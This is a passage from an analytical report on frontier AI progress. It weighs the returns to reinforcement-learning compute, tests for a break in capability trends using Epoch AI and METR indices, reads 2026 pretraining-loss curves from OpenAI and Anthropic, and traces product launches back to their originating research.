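A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that it had already reached the third row, with about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected 10× or 100× more RL to bring another jump or two in reasoning ability, after which scaling RL would no longer be cheap. Most further gains from reasoning would then have to come from longer answers.

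He also estimated how much RL compute would match a jump between generations of GPT models, each of which took about 100× more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies suggest that matching such a jump takes about 1,000× more compute per answer. RL needs twice as many factors of ten, or 1,000,000× more compute. For a model like Grok 4, this would take about five years of the world's electricity production. The estimate multiplies several rough ratios, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it would have to be too high by several factors of ten for such a jump to be practical.

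Ord attributes the poor returns to the sparse feedback in RL, where a long attempt may receive only one score. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

### Whether a better RL recipe changes the forecast

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL gains come largely with longer answers, but finds little evidence for the 10,000× figure. Ord read two slopes from a few points on charts that originally had no numbers on their compute axes. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs. Better algorithms and more varied tasks have probably made the RL slope steeper since then.

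The best public evidence on this comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours training models on mathematics problems. For a fixed model and set of problems, they found that the success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

gain = (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^B)

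The midpoint is the amount of compute that delivers half the possible gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. In one set of experiments, B was about 2 for the best recipe, ScaleRL. With that value, a model gets 10% of the possible gain at a third of the midpoint, 90% at three times the midpoint and 99% at ten times. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half.

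ScaleRL combines existing techniques. Epoch AI points out that its curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the procedure DeepSeek used. A company could therefore get much more from the same RL compute than Ord's charts imply. Most changes to the recipe only helped a model reach its ceiling sooner, but a few raised the ceiling. In one version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%.

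The ceiling also supports part of Ord's case. If a company keeps training the same model on the same problems, the returns eventually almost vanish, which is worse than the slow, steady gains he assumed. To keep improving the model, the company needs more than additional RL compute. Khatri and colleagues found that allowing longer answers raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. Using a larger model helped even more, surpassing the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute.

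### Whether the cost of thinking lasts

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 30-fold increase in the cost of an answer in about one and a half to two years.

Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens, on a setting with little thinking. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of three, equivalent to a factor of about five per year.

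Part of the saving comes from distilling a large model's long answers into a smaller model. Developers can also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. In both cases, later training replaces some of the compute that the first model spent on thinking. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in ordinary work, so the measured fall in price could be exaggerated.

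Falling prices only partly answer Ord's argument, because they mainly help people who are content with last year's best performance. Those who want this year's best still have to pay for the longest answers. Ord has also argued that the cost of the best performance may be growing exponentially, and that this matters if it grows faster than the amount of work a model can do. He notes that a model that can do tasks three times as long for three times the cost is just as competitive with human workers as before.

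*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, bases its reply on this comparison and proposes measuring the cost of a task as a fraction of what a person would charge for it. Suppose a model costs $5 to run on a job for which a person would charge $100, and a later model costs $40 to run on a job for which a person would charge $800. The later model uses eight times as much compute per job, but its cost is still 5% of the human price. If it had cost $40 to run on the original $100 job, the fraction would have risen to 40%. Only this second kind of increase brings AI closer to costing more than people.

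Redwood suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts use invented data to illustrate the idea, so they can't show which kind was more common. The distinction doesn't change the conclusion about early reasoning models. The MATH level 5 questions were the same size for Sonnet 3.6 and Sonnet 3.7, so the 28 points that came with longer answers also count as inference scaling by Redwood's definition. The distinction matters more for software projects and other long tasks, where a harder job takes more steps.

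METR (2026) proposes a related measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. METR estimates that in the NanoGPT speedrun, people need very roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each further 1% improvement. Tracking how much agents achieve for the same money would test Redwood's argument.

### Whether RL adds ability or brings it out

The gain at equal length raises a further question, which is whether RL teaches a model anything new. The best-known argument against comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

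pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and after RL it solves A 90% of the time and B never. The average score on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better on one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The team also read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of them, at least one solution had valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. Distillation,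 which trains a model to imitate a stronger one, improved results at every number of attempts. The team concluded that distillation adds new reasoning and current RL does not.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) complicate that conclusion in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They point out that during RL, a model typically makes 8 attempts at each training problem. A model that succeeds once in 8 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in 256. Further training on that problem therefore can't improve the score at 256 attempts, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it fails other problems it used to solve. They found that RL did enable the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but the overall score fell because the model stopped solving a larger number of others.

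They then designed a version of RL that concentrates on problems the model has not yet solved:

| Test | Attempts | Base model | After GRPO | After their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| | 2 | 76.2% | 81.7% | 81.6% |
| | 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| | 2 | 11.4% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| | 256 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The rise from 53.3% to 63.3% is the strongest sign of new ability here, but AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain amounts to three problems. On the other three tests, the method roughly matched the base model at 256 attempts. A problem can also look impossible by chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

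The table also shows that, on both tests, one attempt after ordinary RL (GRPO) did about as well as two attempts by the base model, provided that something could pick out the correct one. This fits Ord's finding of a small gain at equal length. But Chen and colleagues' experiment left little room for the long reasoning that produced most of the gain in Ord's data. They limited answers to 3,072 tokens during training, while R1-Zero's limit eventually rose to 65,536.

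A base model may also need a little help before RL can add much. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems at or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve. Before each of three rounds of RL, they showed the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems. This raised the average score at 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Some of the gain comes from the teacher's solutions, so the result partly agrees with Yue and colleagues on distillation.

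Longer training may help without a teacher. According to Khatri and colleagues, the ProRL project trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and uncovered solution strategies beyond those of its base model. But NVIDIA, the company behind ProRL, reports in *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* that improvement stagnated after thousands of steps and sometimes reversed.

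Other experiments suggest that short RL training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after RL, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Much of the improvement came from better formatting, though longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RL changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

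Better use of existing skills can produce new abilities, so the dispute is partly about words. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes 100 steps about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it would almost never have solved before, even with 256 attempts.

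This would also explain why the evidence looks different for larger tasks. Epoch AI says RL has enabled models to complete many of the software tasks in METR's tests that earlier models couldn't complete with any amount of thinking. Most of the experiments that found little new ability from RL used small models and short mathematics problems, which a base model can solve by trying repeatedly. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports an emerging consensus that RL mainly makes models more reliable on tasks the base model can already do, but may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of its ability.

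### Ord's forecast a year later

Ord's forecast about RL compute is hard to check because the largest companies keep the figures confidential. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog and so a weak source, reports that the programming-tool company Cursor used 20 times as much RL compute for its Composer 1.5 model as for the previous version, on the same pretrained base, and that post-training then took more compute than pretraining. If that is right, at least two companies have reached the point where more RL adds substantially to the cost of training. The report doesn't show how much the extra compute improved the two companies' models, or whether OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have made the 10× or 100× increases that Ord expected to be the last cheap ones.

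The forecast has done worse on pretraining. Ord wrote when pretraining scaling seemed to have stalled, and there was good evidence for this at the time. According to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and the company's gains over 18 months came from post-training and RL compute alone. That account leaves out the gains from longer answers, which Ord would count separately.

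But SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, and the company's pretraining loss has fallen much faster in 2026 than in earlier years. Pretraining has become a major source of progress again, so Ord's warning that the field might be losing its ability to turn more compute into more intelligence looks wrong for 2026. If Khatri and colleagues' results hold for frontier models, better base models will also raise the limit of what RL can achieve.

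Rapid progress in 2026 does not refute his narrower claim that RL gives poor returns when the base model stays the same. To test it, a company would have to train one base model with several amounts of RL and publish each version's scores at the same answer lengths. OpenAI's charts for o1 came close but showed RL compute and thinking time separately, so outsiders cannot tell how the benefit of one depends on the amount of the other.

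## Reading capability trends and pretraining loss, 2022 to 2026

Plotting many models' scores against their release dates covers far more of the record than comparing single methods or pairs of models, and it can show whether and when progress sped up. If progress sped up soon after an important new method arrived, that would suggest that methods matter a great deal, while a straight trend would suggest that the gains came from steady growth in compute.

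### Testing for a trend break

A trend line that can change slope once always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, because it has more freedom to follow chance variation. A closer fit is therefore poor evidence that the slope changed. A fairer test is to fit both lines to only the earlier models' scores and see which better predicts the later ones.

The analysts behind Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this test in April on four measures of capability:

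| Measure | What it covers | Faster trend for reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Many benchmarks combined into one score | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, in logarithms | Tasks ranked by how long they take a person | Yes |
| Combined mathematics index | School, contest and research-level problems | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 | Programming tasks with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

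METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Agents are typically several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

Epoch's analysts compared eight curves. Three use straight lines: one line throughout, one line with a single break at whatever date fits best, and two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five steepen continuously, ranging from a gentle logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. For the ECI, the analysts fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its prediction error on models released in the next six months. They repeated this, adding one model at a time, until the data ran out. They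 also dropped individual models to see whether a different curve would perform best.

The two separate lines gave the best predictions across the three measures that sped up. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models had. The analysts plotted METR's measure as the logarithm of the time horizon, so improving twice as fast on it means the horizon doubles in half the time.

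Several of the steepening curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the test is good evidence that progress sped up but poor evidence about the exact rate. That uncertainty matters for forecasting because a straight line and a hyperbola that agree today soon diverge. The two-line model also benefited from hindsight, since by 2026 the analysts already knew that reasoning models had done well and could group the models accordingly.

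Epoch does not attribute the break to a single cause. Within a few months, developers had started using more RL, training models to write out their reasoning, and spending more compute on each answer.

### The size of the speed-up

Epoch AI has since repeated the calculation for the ECI with data from 1 September 2026. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024.

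The trend line for reasoning models also started higher than the one for non-reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the two lines stood at 137.3 and about 132.6. The difference of 4.7 points equals almost nine months of progress at the older rate.

The faster trend was steady through mid-2026. The best score rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and at 15.0 from there to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The rate may have increased since then. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, posted on 30 November 2026, Ivanov gives Epoch's figure for the frontier as 16.6 points a year. That would fit a run of strong models in the autumn, but Epoch recalculates the index as it adds benchmarks, which can change the slope by itself.

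### Other explanations for the faster trend

The extra 8 points a year may be a one-time gain from scaling up RL while it still used little compute, rather than a lasting change of pace. If so, the trend should fall back towards its old slope once RL uses as much compute as pretraining. The ECI showed no such slowdown by June 2026, 21 months after o1-preview, but pretraining was improving again by then and could have offset smaller gains from RL.

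The industry's trend also hides differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in late 2026 that the 2024 break came from OpenAI alone. OpenAI sped up and overtook every other company, so its models then set the frontier. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Epoch's scores are consistent with this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by about 22 points a year from there to Claude Fable 5.

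In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR attributed most of the company's recent acceleration to AI helping with the research. On nostalgebraist's reading, the acceleration may instead have come from large-scale RL, from which OpenAI had benefited a year earlier. Two companies each doubling their pace once, at different times, is weaker evidence for further doublings than one company doubling its pace twice.

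A one-time jump from a larger model can also look like a change of slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart of Anthropic's models and shows that they fit a one-time jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's trend line has no separate jump, so its slope is steeper. With so few models, either reading is possible.

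Epoch raises a different concern, that the three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. Both suit RL because their answers are easy to check, and other tasks may have improved less. Of the four measures, only WeirdML supports this concern. It allows few attempts and no tools, which differs from the conditions developers have trained for, and a single straight line predicts its scores best. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so this fit could easily miss a change in trend.

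The scale is partly a choice. The mathematics index uses an S-shaped curve to convert the share of correct answers into a measure of ability, and the ECI uses a similar model. On this kind of curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a set of equally hard questions counts as the same gain in ability as a rise from 95% to 98%. A different curve would space the same test results differently, which could make the 2024 bend milder or sharper. The ECI and the time horizon are also less independent than they look, because both depend on the kinds of task that companies train for.

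METR's trend held up in one detailed check. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, although people sometimes fail and some of the times are guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less reliable, since a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every time by the same amount moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

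However, the check could not cover one possible bias. If METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, it has underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary expert, and the real trend is faster than the published one. The problem is likely to grow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest capability update, reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

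### The claim that pretraining had stalled

While reasoning models improved, many people concluded that pretraining had stalled. Their main evidence was GPT-4.5, a larger model than GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.6 on the ECI, below the 142.7 scored by o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores do not overlap. If SemiAnalysis is right that o1 was built on GPT-4o, then RL on a smaller base model had achieved more than a new, larger base model.

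GPT-4.5 nevertheless did well for a model without reasoning, and it looked disappointing mainly because of what it was compared with. It scored two points above Epoch's trend for non-reasoning models, which stood at 135.6 on the day GPT-4.5 was released, although it is one of the ten models used to draw that trend.

Benchmark scores mix the effects of pretraining and everything after it, so they could not settle the question. Pretraining loss can separate the two, but the largest companies had kept it secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. It argues that developers should use pretraining loss to compare their progress and to agree on safety limits.

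Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For every token in a text that the model has not seen, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take the negative natural logarithm of each probability and average the results. Going backwards from the average gives the typical probability of the correct token:

typical probability = e^(−loss)

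OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column follows from the formula:

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
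| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

According to Pachocki, writing out a chain of reasoning does not lower pretraining loss, so the loss record leaves out most of what o1 added. This omission makes the record useful to compare with measures that include reasoning.

### Loss and capability compared

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and set out the weaknesses of loss as a measure. Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the losses of several OpenAI models next to Anthropic's version of the capability index, called AECI. Epoch's scores for the same models are similar:

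| Model | Release | Loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on AECI. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to RL. A rough comparison with GPT-4.5 suggests that the base model contributed little. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than one point. The nearly identical losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 also support the SemiAnalysis report that OpenAI built all three on the same base model.

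The same pattern holds over a longer period. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, although they are nearly three years apart. On the ECI, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-5.2 scores 153.3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have about the same loss, but score 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. For these models, nearly all the measured improvement came after pretraining, from RL, other post-training and longer answers.

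Raschka reads OpenAI's chart as proof that pretraining never plateaued, while Mowshowitz reads it as showing almost no progress in pretraining at OpenAI from 2023 to late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5. Raschka is describing whether the method works, and Mowshowitz how much progress OpenAI made with it. OpenAI did stop releasing better base models for most of that period, since GPT-5.2 had roughly the same loss as GPT-4. But pretraining still worked. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and scored higher as a result, and losses in 2026 are far lower still. People who saw GPT-4.5 as the end of pretraining mistook one company's choices and difficulties for a limit of the method.

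The GPT-4.5 team probably read the result this way at the time. Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for training models, reports that the team trusted loss on unseen text more than benchmarks, and that small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in what a model can do.

### Progress at a fixed loss

OpenAI's record covers one company with an unusual history. Ivanov, who did the work at the research group Aether, asked how much models with equally good bases improve over time, and used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The sample contains 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with sizes from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model on fresh text and fitted this equation:

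ECI = constant + a × loss + b × release date

The coefficient b shows how much the score rises each year among models with the same loss. It came out at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period:

share of progress at fixed loss = 6.9 ÷ 13.3 = 52%

The interval for the share is 35% to 75%. The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, a good fit for something so simple.

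So about half of the progress in open models came without any improvement in the base model's loss, compared with nearly all of the progress from GPT-4o to o3. The two results are compatible because Ivanov's data covers only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump that came with the first ones, and because developers of open models kept improving their base models throughout.

The 52% associated with release date covers everything that improved over those 18 months without changing the loss, including better RL, longer answers and training on tasks that resemble the tests. Ivanov warns that the figure may not hold for closed models, or if companies had agreed to cap their loss and put all their effort into RL. The remaining 48% does not isolate the contribution of scale, because a developer can lower the loss with better data or a better architecture as well as with more compute.

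### The fall in loss in 2026

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fits two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

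The factor of seven depends on how one fits the trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR now gives a range of four to ten. Only 13 models are published, and the 2026 models alone determine the steeper line.

The earlier line also averages over very different periods. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so the loss fell by about 0.08 in roughly a year or less, at least several times the fitted rate of 0.022. It then hardly changed for almost three years, except in GPT-4.5. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026 after the supposed break, has about the same loss as GPT-4.5. By this reading, OpenAI took 14 months to return to GPT-4.5's level, then went well beyond it within a few months.

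Anthropic's curve, which goes back to Claude 1 in 2023, is a partial check. It is based on Anthropic's own code, so only its slope can be compared with OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling. The curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

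### Doubts about the measurement

Toby Ord, whose estimates of the returns to RL appear above, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it, partly because the test set contains only code. Companies have put more and more code into their training data, so newer models could be getting better at predicting code without improving as much at other text.

Ivanov measured loss separately on web text, on code and on a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measurements agreed closely, and the estimate of 52% barely changed with the choice of text, which makes it less likely that code gives a misleading ranking of models. The data cannot rule out that OpenAI in particular changed its training data in early 2026, since the sample includes none of its closed models.

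A change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could also distort the curve. OpenAI used one tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another, with a larger vocabulary, from GPT-4o onwards. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. Suppose that the old tokenizer splits a piece of code into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950. A new model that predicts the whole piece exactly as well as GPT-4 would have the same total loss of 910, spread over fewer tokens:

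910 ÷ 950 = 0.958 per token

It would appear worse than GPT-4, at 0.91, although it is just as good. An uncorrected change could therefore hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were, which would exaggerate the break. But a switch in 2024 could not have produced the 2026 drop.

OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Kaplan adds that a company can change its loss by altering the mixture of training data or the format of the test. Mowshowitz thinks the drop could be an artefact but doubts it. The size of the drop supports him, because an artefact would have to account for a fall of more than 0.1 within months. So does the fact that the models with the lowest losses are also the ones that began to solve famous problems in mathematics.

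### Why the capability indices did not bend

Capability scores have not sped up as much as one would expect if base models had suddenly started improving so much faster. At the rate implied by GPT-4.5, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would add 50 points to the index, more than three years of progress at the recent pace. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026.

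Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested an explanation in a note on 5 December. They think models differ in how well the base model predicts text and in how effectively the finished model uses additional output tokens. Benchmarks don't limit how much a model writes, so they reward both. In 2024 and 2025 OpenAI improved its models' use of long answers while its base models did not improve, and in 2026 the base models improved. Overall performance could therefore rise at a steady pace while the source of the gains changed.

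METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note received less review than METR's reports. The hypothesis fits the models in the table above, where o1 and o3 gained through reasoning and GPT-4.5 through pretraining. If it is right, a steady trend in the ECI is weak evidence for a steady cause. An analyst who saw only the index would see one straight line from late 2024 to mid-2026 and could easily attribute all of the gains to reasoning.

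Benchmarks may also be missing the latest gains, because a test that most models pass cannot show how much better the newest one is. METR's remark that capabilities are getting harder to measure gives this some support. If so, loss would be the more informative measure for 2026, as the ECI was for 2024 and 2025.

### Why loss cannot separate compute from methods

The chart shows release dates on its horizontal axis but doesn't show compute. If the method stays the same and compute grows steadily, the loss should fall by less each year. An acceleration therefore implies that compute suddenly grew much faster, that the method or data improved, or both.

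The loss figures do not even show how much effective compute grew. Rearranging the scaling-law equation gives

growth in effective compute = ((old loss − floor) ÷ (new loss − floor))^(1 ÷ exponent)

For a fall from 0.90 to 0.76, the answer depends on a floor and an exponent that OpenAI has not published. These are illustrative values:

| Assumed floor | Assumed exponent | Growth in effective compute |
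|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 5× |
| 0 | 0.05 | 29× |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 74× |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 5,500× |

Even if outsiders knew that the right figure was 29×, the chart wouldn't show how OpenAI reached it. OpenAI could have used 29 times the compute with its old recipe, or three times the compute with a recipe about ten times as efficient.

Public information suggests a mixture of causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, criticised METR for leaving out what he considers the obvious explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then recovered. Around March 2026, close to METR's break, OpenAI finished a model internally named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI solved its training problems, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and then used the computers it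 had acquired in the meantime for one or more larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for such a run, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months.

gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that other explanations should have to beat it. If he is right, the steep slope is largely a catch-up and should flatten once the backlog is used up. Faster research with the help of AI would predict that it continues. Anthropic's November model is some evidence against a pure catch-up, because Anthropic had no comparable stall to recover from and its loss still dropped sharply.

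凤凰网 quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10^26 FLOP each, and often much less. 10^26 FLOP is about 170 times what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla in 2022, but McCandlish was correcting people who had assumed far more. Anyone who attributed Anthropic's progress to enormous training runs now has to give more of the credit to methods and data.

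To separate the effect of scale from that of better methods and data, analysts would need the training compute for each loss, which is why Raschka asked for the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lay below the curve through the older ones, the vertical distance would show the reduction in loss from better methods and data. Separating methods from data would take an experiment of the kind Millidge proposed. Even then, any part of the gain that depends on scale would be due to the method and the compute budget together.

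## Tracing product launches back to their research

Launch histories can show which research a product came from and how long that research took to reach users, whereas trends in capability and loss show only how fast models improved. But launch histories are informative only if nobody picks the examples to fit a conclusion. Someone who studies only o1-preview will conclude that progress comes from new methods, while studying only GPT-5 will suggest that it comes from assembling known ones. It is fairer to fix a list of launches first and then trace every one.

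Nine well-known launches between November 2022 and August 2025 make a workable sample, though two were not ordinary products. Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs, but at first gave few outsiders access to it. The systems that reached gold-medal level at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad were experimental.

### Nine launches and their origins

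The starting point for each launch is the latest published result that it clearly depended on. Besides the reinforcement learning (RL) behind o1, there are four:

- InstructGPT (OpenAI, January 2022) was a version of GPT-3 that the company had trained with RL to give answers people rated highly.
- WebGPT (OpenAI, December 2021) was a language model that could search the web and quote what it found.
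- SWE-agent (Princeton University, spring 2024) gave a model commands for opening, editing and testing code.
- FunSearch (Google DeepMind, December 2023) had a model write many variants of a short program, scored them automatically, and returned the best ones to the model for further improvement.

A launch counts as new if it revealed a method that nobody had publicly shown to work at scale. The last column gives the time until a rival offered something comparable, though what counts as comparable is often a matter of judgement.

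| Launch | Research it rested on | First published | Lag | New or packaged | Matched by a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, November 2022) | InstructGPT | OpenAI, January 2022 | 10 months | Packaged | 4 months (Anthropic's Claude) |
| o1-preview (OpenAI, September 2024) | Large-scale RL on reasoning | At the launch | None | New | 2 months (Alibaba's QwQ) |
| Deep Research (Google, December 2024) | WebGPT | OpenAI, December 2021 | 36 months | Packaged | 2 months (OpenAI) |
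| Deep research (OpenAI, February 2025) | o1's RL | OpenAI, September 2024 | 5 months | Known method, new kind of task | At most 8 months (Alibaba) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Code (Anthropic, February 2025) | o1's RL; SWE-agent | OpenAI, September 2024; Princeton, spring 2024 | 5 months from o1 | Packaged | 2 months (OpenAI's Codex CLI) |
| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | o1's RL | OpenAI, September 2024 | 7 months | Known method, scaled up | Already roughly matched (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
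| AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, May 2025) | FunSearch | Google DeepMind, December 2023 | 17 months | Known method, extended | 4 months (Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve) |
| Olympiad systems (OpenAI and Google DeepMind, July 2025) | o1's RL, plus unpublished work on proofs | Only in part | Unknown | Partly new | Within days (each other) |
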